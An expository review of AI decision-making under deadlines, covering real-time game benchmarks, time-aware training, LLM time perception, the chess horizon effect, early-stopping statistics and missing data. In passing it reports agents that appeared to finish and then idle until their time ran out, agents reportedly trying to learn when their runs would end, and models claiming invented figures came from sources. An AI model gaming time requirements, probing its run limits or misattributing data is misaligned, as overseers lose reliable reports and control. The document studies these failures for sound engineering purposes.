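*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses real time instead of tokens. Its benchmark, RealtimeBench, has 180 tasks in six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. The games keep running while the model chooses an action, and the model's previous command stays in effect until it sends a new one. A score of 100 means reaching a set target, such as clearing 260 lines in Tetris.

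Pan and colleagues distinguish response latency, the time from observation to reply, from action age, the time from observation until the action takes effect. The two differ when a game accepts commands only at certain moments. In one game of Snake, the snake moved every 667 milliseconds and the model took 824 to reply. Turning left was safe at the observed position, but the snake had moved down a row by the time it turned, and it hit a deadly object. If the observation coincided with a move, the turn could take effect only after 1,334 milliseconds, about half a second after the reply. In that case, replying in 700 milliseconds would not have made the snake turn any sooner, but replying in 660 would have let it turn one move earlier.

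The main comparison was between GPT-6.1-sol, a slow reasoning model, and Jev, a fast "decision model" that scores a fixed list of choices instead of writing out an answer. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six games when they were paused, but when they were running it scored 1.51 on average, compared with 13.51 for Jev. The table shows the scores of these and some other models with the games running.

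| Model | Mean response latency | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| JevK5 4B | 0.25 s | 7.42 |
| Jev | 0.52 s | 13.51 |
| StartLux 27B | 0.82 s | 16.62 |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | 1.60 s | 5.95 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 7.72 s | 2.44 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 18.97 s | 1.51 |

Speed is necessary here but not sufficient. The fastest model scored less than half as much as StartLux 27B, which had the highest average score. These scores may overstate the models' abilities, because each model received a written description of the game and did not have to spend time interpreting images.

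### Slow reasoning between games

Whereas AgileThinker consults a slow model during the game, Pan and colleagues use one between games, in a method called TORSI (Two-Timescale Offline Recursive Self-Improvement). Jev first plays a set of practice tasks. GPT-6.1-sol then studies its failures, tries alternative moves from saved positions with the game paused or slowed, and writes short instructions. One instruction for Mario is to release the jump button before jumping again. Jev tests draft instructions at full speed, and GPT-6.1-sol revises them. The system adopts the new instructions for a game only if they raise Jev's score on separate validation tasks.

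Two rounds of this raised Jev's average on held-out test tasks from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six games. Both kinds of practice, the slow model's experiments and Jev's trials, seem to matter. After one round, the full method scored 19.35, compared with 13.07 without the experiments and 14.14 without the trials. However, Pan and colleagues did not give each version the same amount of practice.

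The instructions also helped other models. StartLux 4B improved from 12.22 to 25.05, but about four-fifths of this gain came from one obstacle-avoidance game, where its score rose from 2 to 65. StartLux 27B improved by about 4 points on average and got worse in two games.

Like the stopping tables that Hansen and Zilberstein computed in advance, TORSI does the slow work at a time when delay does no harm. But it requires saved positions that it can replay, which are available in a simulator but not in a hospital ward. Where replay is impossible or each situation is new, running a slow model alongside the fast one may be the only way to use careful reasoning.

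### Training on a running clock

AgileThinker fixes in advance how the two processes share each step. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a single model, Qwen3-4B, to decide when to reason and when to act. Its three-part method used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward, on versions of Snake and the road-crossing game Frogger.

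One approach is to train the model against a running clock, so that it loses reward if it reasons for too long. Another is to insert each new state of the game into the model's reasoning as soon as it occurs, instead of waiting until the model has acted. The model can then change its plan when, for example, a car approaches. Wu and colleagues found that models without such training often reject new information that arrives partway through their reasoning.

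The third part is to speed up the clock gradually. If training lasts N steps and the clock changes every κ steps, each change multiplies the number of tokens per game step by

ρ = (Δ_end/Δ_start)^(κ/N),

where Δ_start and Δ_end are the first and last values. Schneider and colleagues started at 1,600 tokens and changed the clock every 40 steps over 640 steps of training. For a final value of 50, ρ is about 0.81, so each change cuts the available time by roughly a fifth.

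The table shows the share of the possible reward on Snake as they added each part, for the kinds of task used in training.

| Training | 200 tokens per step | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused game | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Running clock | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| With new states added | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| With gradual speed-up | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

New states helped most at the slower setting, and the gradual speed-up helped most at the faster ones. On a kind of Snake task that the model had not seen in training, the full method scored 0.89, 0.73 and 0.60, and the gradual speed-up added only 0.03 at the fastest setting.

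Schneider and colleagues also counted logic errors (bad moves) and real-time errors (failures to move in time) on an unseen Frogger task. At 50 tokens per step, the model trained on a paused game lost every game to real-time errors. A model trained with a fixed limit on its reasoning always moved in time but lost 76% of its games to logic errors. The model trained with all three parts won 69% of its games, losing 19% to real-time errors and 12% to logic errors. At 400 tokens per step, the model with the fixed limit did slightly better, winning 97% of its games against 95% for the model trained with all three parts.

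AgileThinker earned only 18% of the possible reward on average on the unseen tasks in this study. This does not contradict the earlier result, because Schneider and colleagues used a much smaller model trained only on paused games and allowed at most 400 tokens per step, while Wen and colleagues allowed at least 4,000. If the planner has written only a few sentences, the second process has little to read.

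It is unclear how well the training would work elsewhere, because Schneider and colleagues tested one small model on two simple games, with time measured in tokens. Their training also gradually speeds up the environment, which designers can do in a game but not in the physical world.

### Keeping track of time

To use its time well, a model needs an estimate of how much has passed. But a language model has no internal clock, and the text it processes contains no information about time unless someone adds it.

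*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tests whether models adapt to a deadline in negotiations. Two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, playing a hiring manager and a candidate, had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree on an employment contract. Each message used up time as if spoken at a normal rate of 150 words per minute. The models reached agreement in 4% of negotiations when they learned the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when each message also showed the remaining time.

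The offers were about equally good in both conditions, but the odds of acceptance were over six times higher when the models could see the remaining time. Sehgal and colleagues also replaced the time limit with a limit of five to nine messages, and the models then agreed in 98–100% of cases. Negotiations without a displayed clock lasted 6.7 messages on average, so the models generally had enough turns to reach a deal. The comparison is not exact because a message limit, unlike a time limit, does not penalize long messages.

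The way the system presents the deadline makes a large difference. Telling GPT-5.1-chat-latest at every turn that the deadline was approaching, without giving a number, worked better than showing the seconds left. Repeating the original time limit at every turn helped much less. Sehgal and colleagues also told models to estimate the remaining time themselves before each message. The percentages of negotiations that ended in agreement were as follows:

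| Model | Limit given once | Model estimates time | Remaining time shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7 | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3 | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3 | 14.3 | 35.3 |

In the original experiment, showing models the time significantly improved agreement rates in only five of ten model configurations. In some of the others, the models almost never reached agreement under either condition, so the test is weak evidence about their sense of time.

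Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how long they would take on each of 68 tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the true duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models tended to underestimate, and their estimates had no significant correlation with the actual times. Estimates made after the work were no more reliable. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken about 8 seconds, but 30 seconds for tasks that had taken 10 minutes.

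The same output can take very different times on different hardware. Garikaparthi gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre processor and 20 on a consumer one. The model can't tell from the prompt which processor it is running on.

Newer agents can do much better with access to a clock. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave three agents a tool for checking the time and asked them to work on 222 tasks for set times, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When asked for 16 times as much work on the same task, Astra ran about 12 times longer and Fable only 1.9 times longer.

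A clock is useful only if the agent checks it. Fable had 75 seconds for one hard question but reasoned for ten minutes before looking at the clock. It then counted from that moment and answered after 15 minutes.

Even Astra would do poorly against a hard deadline, since it overran by more than 5% in 34% of runs, though usually by a small amount. The instruction was to work "for a full" period and not to finish before a certain moment, so a direct test of deadlines might give better results. An agent could also finish on time without working for the whole period. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then sleep until the period was nearly over or had ended.

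When no time was set, the agents were less accurate at predicting how long they would take. Their forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and most were too high. After a task, Sol's estimate of the time spent was typically off by 7%, but this accuracy came from timestamps and similar clues in its records. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed these clues, its typical error grew to a factor of 5.4, mostly because of short questions. With a tool that reported elapsed time, all three agents' estimates were almost exact.

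### Timekeeping outside the model

Garikaparthi argues that models need a better built-in sense of time and that external timestamps are not enough. This may be right for planning, since an agent can't learn from a clock how long its next task will take. But the surrounding software can do most of the timekeeping needed to meet a hard deadline, and do it more reliably than the models in these studies.

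The software should measure elapsed time and put the remaining time into each message, so the model doesn't have to estimate it or look it up. Designers should test different wordings of the remaining time, because the best one varies between models. The software should also predict response times from measurements on the actual equipment, not from the model's estimates.

Second, the software should enforce the deadline. Suppose an answer must arrive within 60 seconds, delivery takes 1 second, and in tests 99% of answers finish within 6 seconds of a signal to stop reasoning. The software should send that signal no later than 53 seconds after the start, whatever the model is doing. The agent should not have access to this timer. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko kept theirs outside the agent's working environment, and they cite a report that agents, apparently in internal OpenAI tests, tried to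 find out when their runs would end.

Third, the software should record when each observation was made and check its age before carrying out an action. If the gripper can tolerate an error of 5 cm and the parcel moves at 0.5 metres per second, a robot that aims at the parcel's last observed position can tolerate a delay of 0.1 seconds. If the robot aims ahead, and the belt may accelerate at up to 0.2 metres per second squared, the limit is about 0.7 seconds. The software should not carry out an action based on an older observation, even if the action arrives before the deadline.

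The model must still decide how to use the time, for example whether to accept an offer or continue a line of reasoning when 30 seconds are left. The software can give the model the remaining time, but the negotiation results show that some models still use it poorly.

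## What is lost when an evaluation is cut short

Stopping a computation early usually makes its answer less precise. It can also bias the answer by pushing errors in one direction. Unlike bias, imprecision tends to average out over many decisions. If a route planner's distance estimates for 100 trips are each off by up to 10 km in either direction, their total will be nearly right. If the planner runs out of time before adding the last few streets of each trip, all 100 estimates will be too low, and so will their total.

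### The horizon effect

A chess program can rarely search to the end of the game. It stops after a set number of half-moves (turns by one player) and scores the positions it has reached, for example by counting the pieces. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) described an error this causes, called the horizon effect. The program cannot account for a loss that it does not detect when it scores a position, so it may prefer a move that only delays the loss beyond the end of the search.

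ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* presents Berliner's classic example, in which White is certain to lose a bishop and the program looks about three half-moves ahead. In a simplified version, the program's bishop, worth 3 pawns, is trapped, and the opponent will capture it next turn. The program can make a quiet move that changes nothing, or push a pawn to attack the opponent's rook, worth 5. The opponent can safely capture this pawn, but doing so takes a turn. A search of three half-moves finds these lines:

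| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Program's next move | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | Takes the bishop | Quiet move | −3 |
| Pawn attacks rook | Takes the pawn | Quiet move | −1 |
| Pawn attacks rook | Takes the bishop | Pawn takes the rook | +2 |

The program assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so the pawn push scores −1 and the quiet move −3. It therefore gives up the pawn. The bishop is still trapped, and the opponent takes it a turn later, for a total loss of 4. If the program had searched four half-moves ahead, it would have found this and chosen the quiet move.

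Searching further does not always help. Suppose a second pawn can attack the rook in the same way. A search of five half-moves has room for both sacrifices. The program scores this line −2 and again ranks it above the quiet move, although the real loss will be 5. It chooses correctly at a depth of four, wrongly at five and correctly again at six. If it deepened its search one half-move at a time until a deadline, extra computing time could give it a worse move.

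These errors are biased because the program picks the move with the highest score. A line with a hidden loss scores too high, so the program is more likely to choose it.

The usual remedy is quiescence search. When the ordinary search ends, the program keeps examining captures until the player to move has none worth making, then scores the position. This works when the program has one pawn to sacrifice. The extended search shows that the opponent can take the bishop, so the program scores the pawn push −4 and chooses the quiet move.

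The error returns when there are two pawns to sacrifice. The three half-moves are now a pawn sacrifice, its capture and a second pawn sacrifice. The quiescence search adds the capture of the second pawn, since taking the bishop would lose the rook. The program then has nothing to capture, so the search stops with a score of −2 and the bishop still on the board.

Berliner argued in *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974) that the horizon effect can cause errors in any program that combines a maximum depth with a quiescence procedure. To remove the effect, a program would have to continue each line until every feature it scores had settled, not just the number of pieces. That takes much more searching if the score also depends on features such as king safety. Berliner's own program, CAPS-II, followed far fewer moves from each position and regularly looked 10 half-moves ahead, compared with 5 for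 the best programs of the time. It solved some deep tactical problems but did not play complete games well. Tony Marsland, quoted on the Chessprogramming Wiki, still called the effect an unresolved defect in 1992.

Any planner that looks a fixed distance ahead can miss consequences that fall just beyond it. A warehouse robot that scores its plans over the next ten minutes may keep delivering parcels instead of recharging, even if its battery will run out in the eleventh minute.

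### When the valuable answers come late

A hard deadline removes some kinds of answers more than others. If difficult cases take longer, most of the lost answers will be to those cases, where careful reasoning may be worth most.

Barazandeh and colleagues measured this loss in simulated laboratory decisions. The model had to judge a sample from one, three or five noisy measurements. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point, accepting a bad one lost 1, and rejecting earned 0, apart from a tiny deduction for time. If p is the probability that the sample is good given the measurements, accepting it is worth 2p − 1 points on average. The researchers set the probability of every possible state of the sample, so they could calculate this value exactly. If the model answered late, the sample was rejected by default, so answering on time could improve the score only if the model accepted the sample.

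Multiplying the share of answers that arrive on time by the average gain of all answers over the fallback overestimates a slow model's value if the late answers would have gained more than the on-time ones. Suppose that half of the answers arrive on time and gain 0.05 on average, while the late half would have gained 0.35. The average over all answers is 0.2, so the estimate is 0.1 per decision. The system receives only half of 0.05, or 0.025, which is a quarter of the estimate.

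To derive the error, let T be 1 for an answer that arrives on time and 0 for a late one, and let v be its gain over the fallback. The prediction is E[T]E[v], while the delivered value is E[Tv]. The difference is

E[T]E[v] − E[Tv] = −Cov(T, v),

where the covariance measures how punctuality and value vary together. Now let t be the share of answers on time, and let v_on and v_late be the average gains of the on-time and late answers. The average gain of all answers is t·v_on + (1 − t)·v_late, and the delivered value is t·v_on. Substituting these gives

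error = t(1 − t)(v_late − v_on).

In the example, the error is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075, the gap between 0.1 and 0.025. If some answers are invalid, the error is multiplied by the share that are valid. The error is zero when all answers are on time or all are late, and for a given difference in value it is largest when half are on time. It cannot be calculated from the on-time rate and the average gain alone, because it also depends on which answers were late.

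Barazandeh and colleagues recorded Claude Haiku 5.5's answers to 1,200 decisions with a 60-second limit, then applied shorter deadlines to the recorded arrival times to see which answers a deadline removes. The table groups the thinking-mode answers by number of reasoning tokens.

| Reasoning tokens | Answers | Average gain | On time at 2.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 540 | 0.049 | 96.7% |
| 1–150 | 206 | 0.015 | 10.2% |
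| 151–400 | 306 | 0.278 | 0% |
| More than 400 | 148 | 0.526 | 0% |

Overall, 45% of the thinking answers met the 2.1-second deadline. Their average gain was 0.05, against 0.25 for the late answers. Multiplying the on-time rate by the average gain of all the thinking answers predicts a value of 0.073 per decision, but the actual value was 0.023. Part of this gap came from pooling different kinds of decision. When the researchers made a separate prediction for each group of similar decisions and averaged the results, they got 0.047, still twice the actual value. For fast mode, which was nearly always on time, the predicted and actual values almost matched.

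The prediction overstated thinking mode's advantage over fast mode by 0.024 per decision, and by 0.019 in the repeat, so the evidence for the overstatement is stronger than the evidence for the ranking of the two modes. The overstatement does not show that longer reasoning caused the larger gains, because the decisions that needed more reasoning may also have had more at stake.

The deadline also shifted the system's decisions towards rejection. In thinking mode, the model accepted 231 samples, but only 45 of these answers arrived within 2.1 seconds. Acceptances took a median of 4.6 seconds and rejections 2.0. The direction of the simple prediction's error depends on the fallback decision used when an answer is late. When Barazandeh and colleagues rescored the same answers with acceptance as the fallback, the simple prediction understated thinking's advantage at deadlines of 4 and 6 seconds.

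A separate comparison of hosted models shows more directly that difficult cases take longer. The researchers called a decision hard if two simple rules based on the measurements both gave the wrong action. Median response time rose from 2.8 seconds on easy decisions to 7.8 on hard ones for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 1.3 to 10.2 for Claude Fable 5.1. Opus chose the best action in 88% of the hard decisions. But with a deadline of 2.1 seconds, no model delivered more than 0.044 per hard decision, compared with 0.422 for an exact calculation.

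Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had a stronger fast mode, showed no clear effect of the deadline. Thinking's advantage grew by only 0.015 between the 2.1-second and 60-second deadlines, and the confidence interval included zero. A late thinking answer may have had less to add, but the study did not test this explanation.

A busy server can make more answers late. Barazandeh and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor and sent it 8 or 56 requests at once. The share of thinking answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%, even though the server's total output tripled. Each answer was generated about half as fast, at 17 tokens per second instead of 36, and started about 8 seconds later. If the first token appears after t₀ seconds and the rest follow at r tokens per second, an answer can meet a deadline of s seconds only if its length is at most about

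r(s − t₀).

The token limit fell from roughly 1,500 to 600, while the median thinking answer under heavy load was about 1,260 tokens long. Fast answers were only seven tokens long, and all arrived on time. The test used simultaneous bursts, which may affect response times differently from ordinary laboratory traffic.

One way to recover some of the loss is to request both modes at once and use the fast answer only if the thinking answer is late. On recorded answers, this slightly outperformed the better single mode at each deadline, by 0.008 points on average. A live test was inconclusive, and sending both requests cost nearly 80% more than thinking alone.

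The error in the simple prediction may not change which model a laboratory should choose. In the comparison of hosted models, the simple and correct estimates led to choices with different net values in only 4 of 42 combinations of deadline and sample value, and none of these differences was statistically clear. The tasks were far simpler than real laboratory work. Each required one final decision about a synthetic sample, and an exact calculation could always do at least as well as a language model. The formula holds for any task, but a laboratory has to measure the size of the error on its own task.

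### Stopping when the result looks good

Stopping an evaluation early because of the results so far can also mislead. Suppose a company compares a new version of a model with the old one on 1,000 questions, and the two are equally good. A single test at the end, at the usual 5% significance level, has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference. If the testers check after every 200 questions and stop as soon as the difference is significant, they have up to five chances to get a false result, which raises the overall chance of one above 5%.

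Pocock (1978) calculated the effect for medical trials in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*. The table shows the chance of at least one false positive when two equally good treatments are compared at equally spaced looks at the data. The last column gives the stricter significance level needed at each look to keep the overall chance at 5%.

| Looks | False positives at the 5% level | Corrected level for each look |
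|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Five independent tests at the 5% level would have a 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, chance of producing at least one false positive. The chance is lower for five looks at accumulating data because each look includes all the earlier data. With 1,000 looks the chance rises to 53%, and with unlimited looks a false positive is certain.

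The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives a false-positive rate of 14.2% for five looks at the data, citing a 1969 paper by Armitage and colleagues, and *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* also gives 14%. The reporting guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives a rate closer to 19% for five interim analyses, but this appears to be the figure for ten. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports that McPherson also found a rate of nearly 20% for ten looks.

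Pocock illustrates the correction with a lymphoma trial that compared two drugs with the same two plus a third. At the last of five analyses, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on three drugs and 23 of 67 on two. This difference is significant at the 5% level but not at the corrected level of 1.58%, so Pocock called it interesting but inconclusive. Such corrections were rare at the time. In his survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 had analysed their results early, and 22 of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules had none.

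Early stopping also exaggerates differences. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so a difference must be √5 (about 2.2) times as large to be significant after 200 questions as after 1,000. If the new version is only slightly better, a test that stops after 200 questions because the difference is significant will greatly overstate the improvement.

A deadline set in advance does not cause this problem. If time runs out after 600 questions, regardless of the results, the testers can analyse those 600 in the usual way, as long as the questions came in random order and each received an answer. But if the test runs many questions in parallel and the hard ones are still unfinished at the deadline, the 600 finished questions are an unusually easy sample.

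A system that repeatedly checks a language model's confidence and accepts the first answer above a threshold faces a similar risk, because each check gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. Designers should therefore measure the accuracy of accepted answers under the schedule of checks the system will use.

### Confidence sequences

Pocock's correction requires the testers to fix the number of looks in advance, whereas a confidence sequence lets them look as often as they like and stop at any time. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018), Howard, Ramdas and colleagues constructed such sequences for many kinds of data, with intervals that shrink towards zero width as data accumulate.

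Let μ be the true value, such as a model's accuracy on all questions of a certain kind, and let C_n be the interval calculated after n questions. An ordinary 95% confidence interval satisfies

P(μ is in C_n) ≥ 0.95 for each n chosen in advance.

A 95% confidence sequence satisfies

P(μ is in C_n for every n) ≥ 0.95.

Each ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, and a tester who watches the intervals as results come in can stop at one that misses. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with at most a 5% chance that any of them ever misses, so the final interval is valid whatever made the tester stop.

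This guarantee requires wider intervals. For answers that are simply right or wrong, one standard construction takes the observed accuracy plus or minus

√((n + 100) ln(4n + 400)) / (2n).

Setting the constant to 100 makes the sequence most efficient at around 800 questions. The table compares the sequence with the ordinary interval for a model that answers about half the questions correctly.

| Questions | Ordinary interval | Confidence sequence | Extra width |
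|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±18.3 points | 87% |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±4.8 points | 55% |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | ±1.6 points | 67% |

A tester using a confidence sequence needs about 2,500 questions to match the precision of an ordinary confidence interval at 1,000. But the test can end much sooner if the result is clear. If the aim is to show that the model gets more than half its answers right, and its true accuracy is 70%, about 90 questions will typically be enough.

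When testers can commit to a few looks, Pocock's method widens the interval less than a confidence sequence does. The increase is 17% for three looks and 23% for five. A confidence sequence is better when nobody knows in advance when the test will end, for example because a decision may become urgent.

Confidence sequences also need assumptions about the data. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) points out that exact guarantees require strong assumptions, such as known limits on each observation. Scores for right-or-wrong answers have such limits, but the financial loss from a bad decision may not. For those cases, the paper develops approximate sequences that rely on large samples, so a system that must decide after 20 observations cannot rely on them. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) distinguishes these approximate sequences from exact ones that only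 start late. No confidence sequence corrects for hard questions that are missing because they timed out.

### What can be certified after truncation

The best outcome after truncation is an error bound that holds wherever the computation stops, like the bounds from Protos or ARA*. An unfinished test can also have such a bound. Suppose a model has answered 600 of 1,000 questions by the deadline, 480 of them correctly. Its accuracy so far is 80%, but its final score could range from 48%, if it gets the rest wrong, to 88%, if it gets them right. This range is wide, but it requires no assumption about which questions were slow.

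Often the system can give only a probability that its answer is right, based on how often answers cut off at the same point were right in earlier tests with the same stopping rule. The average accuracy of all answers, early and late, does not give this probability.

Sometimes a system cannot guarantee anything about the quality of its answer. The chess program in the example has a move and a score of −1, but the score sets no limit on the loss, which turned out to be 4 or 5. A search cannot calculate such a limit without examining what happens after its last half-move. The program's record in other games could show how often its moves are good, but not whether this move is good.

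## Deciding when input data are missing

A system can finish all its computation and still lack a reading that its decision depends on. It must then decide without the reading, wait for it, or decline to decide.

### Absent, late, out-of-date and faulty data

The right response depends on what is wrong with the input. If nobody took the measurement, waiting is pointless. A late reading may still arrive before the deadline. An out-of-date reading limits what the current value can be. For example, if a tank was at 80°C ten minutes ago and its temperature can change by at most 2°C a minute, it is now between 60°C and 100°C. A faulty reading is harder to handle because it arrives on time and may look normal.

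A check for missing data will not catch a faulty value. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a language model was asked for the total price of 14 items but not given the price per item. It correctly answered that it did not have enough information. When the question included an invented price of $3, the model multiplied it by 14 and answered $42. That answer is defensible if the price is treated as an assumption, but on another set of questions, models sometimes claimed that an invented figure came from the source passage.

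### Why data go missing

Statisticians divide missing data into three classes, following a 1976 paper by Rubin. Let X be all the readings that the system would have if nothing were missing, and let M be the pattern of missing readings. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, define the classes as follows:

- Missing completely at random: P(M = m | X) = P(M = m). The chance of a pattern does not depend on any of the readings, as when a nurse forgets to fill in part of a form.
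- Missing at random: P(M = m | X) = P(M = m | X_obs), where X_obs stands for the readings that the system has. For example, a clinic may measure blood sugar only in patients whose recorded weight is above a certain limit.
- Missing not at random: the chance of a pattern depends on the missing values themselves, even given the observed ones. A thermometer that fails above 200°C produces data of this kind.

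Deadlines often produce data that are missing not at random, because the event that the system has to judge may also slow the channel that reports it. A vibration sensor may send more data when a machine shakes violently and so congest its own connection. A laboratory may repeat an abnormal test before releasing the result. In both cases, the readings that miss the deadline are more alarming on average than those that meet it, so a missing reading is some evidence of a problem.

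### Five ways to handle a missing reading

Suppose a control system must either stop a machine or let it continue. The chance of a fault is 0.3 on the evidence so far, but a vibration reading is missing. The reading has a 1/3 chance of being high, which would raise the chance of a fault to 0.7, and a 2/3 chance of being low, which would reduce it to 0.1. Stopping a sound machine and continuing with a faulty one each lose 1 unit, so the system should stop the machine if the chance of a fault is above 0.5.

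The simplest option is imputation, which means filling in a plausible value. The most likely reading is low, so the system fills that in, calculates a 0.1 chance of a fault and continues. Continuing is the right action, but the system underestimates the risk by a factor of three. If missing a fault were four times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the threshold would fall to 0.2. The system would still continue, with an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, compared with 0.7 for stopping.

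A single filled-in value hides uncertainty because later steps treat it as a measurement. In a case from *TrustDABench* (2026), the open model Qwen3.6-27B had to count the people who appeared in both of two files. It detected that one file was missing, treated it as an empty list and reported a count of zero. Zaffran and colleagues recommend giving the predictive model a record of which readings are missing along with the filled-in values, so that it can learn to make less confident predictions when a reading is missing.

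The system can instead average over the possible values. This gives 1/3 × 0.7 + 2/3 × 0.1 = 0.3, which leads to the right action at either threshold. However, the average is only as good as its weights. Suppose that high readings miss the deadline 40% of the time and low ones 5%. Among the readings that miss it, the share that are high is

(1/3 × 0.40) / (1/3 × 0.40 + 2/3 × 0.05) = 0.8.

The chance of a fault is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58, so the system should stop the machine. A system that used the ordinary weights would keep it running. This calculation assumes that, for a given vibration level, faulty machines are no more likely than sound ones to have late readings.

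If nobody knows the weights, the system can compute the best and worst cases. Here the chance of a fault lies between 0.1 and 0.7, whatever made the reading late. If the threshold were 0.8, the system would continue, but at 0.5 this range doesn't determine the choice. The system could minimise the worst expected loss, which is 0.7 for continuing and 0.9 for stopping, so it would continue. This rule can give too much weight to rare values. If one reading in 1,000 would raise the chance of a fault to 0.95, the worst expected loss for continuing would become 0.95 and the system would stop, even though the average chance of a fault would still be about 0.3.

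Waiting makes sense if the reading is likely enough to change the action. Without it, the system continues and has an expected loss of 0.30. With it, the system stops after a high reading, for a loss of 0.3, and continues after a low one, for a loss of 0.1. The reading would therefore change the action one time in three and reduce the expected loss to

1/3 × 0.3 + 2/3 × 0.1 ≈ 0.17.

This calculation resembles the value of computation, except that the system waits for an observation instead of computing further. It should wait if the loss from the delay is less than 0.13 times the chance that the reading arrives in time. If that chance is one half, the system should accept a loss of 0.05 but not 0.08.

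As with a model's late answers, the rule can be wrong when the most important readings are the slowest. With the late rates above, 83% of readings arrive in time, so the rule gives waiting a value of 0.11. But only high readings change the action, and 60% of those arrive in time. The true value is 0.08 if the system keeps the machine running whenever no reading arrives in time. If it stops the machine in those cases, as it should, the value rises to almost 0.11.

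The last option is to abstain, which helps only if it leads to a better decision than the system's own guess. If having an engineer inspect the machine incurs a total loss of 0.2, the system should call one now but act on its own after a low reading. If nobody is available and the machine keeps running, abstaining has the same expected loss as continuing.

### Prediction intervals with missing readings

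A system that predicts a quantity can express its uncertainty as an interval. Conformal prediction sets the width of this interval from past errors. In a simple version, the designer trains a model on some past cases and measures its errors on others, called the calibration set. With 99 calibration cases, the 90% interval is the prediction plus or minus the 90th smallest error. This interval has at least a 90% chance of containing the true value, even if the model is poor. The main condition is that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

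Zaffran and colleagues prove that this guarantee still holds when the system fills in missing values, whatever the reason they are missing, as long as the imputation treats all cases alike. But the guarantee holds only on average across all patterns of missing data. Suppose 90% of patients have complete records and their intervals are right 95% of the time, while the other 10% lack an important measurement and their intervals are right only 45% of the time. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 90%, so the method meets a 90% target even though the intervals are wrong for 55% of the patients who lack the measurement.

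This happens because some missing readings add much more uncertainty than others. Take a linear model in which the readings are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. If one reading is missing, the correct 90% interval extends on each side of the prediction by

1.645 × √(σ² + β²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and β is the weight of the missing reading. With σ = 1, losing a reading with a weight of 0.3 widens the interval by 4%, while losing one with a weight of 3 makes it 3.2 times as wide. In the second case, an interval calibrated on complete data would contain the true value only about 40% of the time.

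One solution is to calibrate separately on past cases with the same pattern of missing data. This works for all three classes of missingness, but a 90% interval needs at least nine such cases. With ten readings there are 1,024 possible patterns, and many of them will have too few past cases.

Zaffran and colleagues instead hide readings in the calibration cases to match the new one. For a new patient with no blood pressure or haemoglobin reading, the exact version of their method works as follows:

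1. Keep the calibration patients who have all the readings that the new patient has.
2. Hide their blood pressure and haemoglobin readings.
3. Fill in the hidden values in the same way as for the new patient.
4. Measure the prediction errors and use them to set the interval.

The exact version discards any calibration patient who lacks, say, a heart rate that the new patient has. A "nested" version keeps every calibration patient and compares each one with the new patient using only the readings both have. These comparisons give a set of possible lower and upper limits, from which it takes the interval. The interval tends to be too wide because many comparisons ignore available readings. In simulations with 20% of readings missing, the exact version met the 90% target almost exactly, even for the worst pattern of missing readings. With 40% missing, the exact version had fewer cases to work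 with, and the nested version gave narrower and more stable intervals.

Zaffran and colleagues also predicted blood platelet levels from seven measurements, using records of 28,855 trauma patients. The ordinary method met the 90% target overall but fell short for patients with complete data. Both new versions exceeded the target for these patients. The comparison left out seven patterns of missing data that had too few patients, so it is weak evidence about rare patterns.

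The proof that the new method works for every pattern of missing data assumes that the data are missing completely at random. The method hides readings from calibration patients so that they can stand in for patients whose readings are really missing. If high readings tend to arrive late, the calibration patients will have too many low readings by comparison, and the interval may be wrong. The guarantee therefore does not cover the kind of missing data that deadlines often produce.

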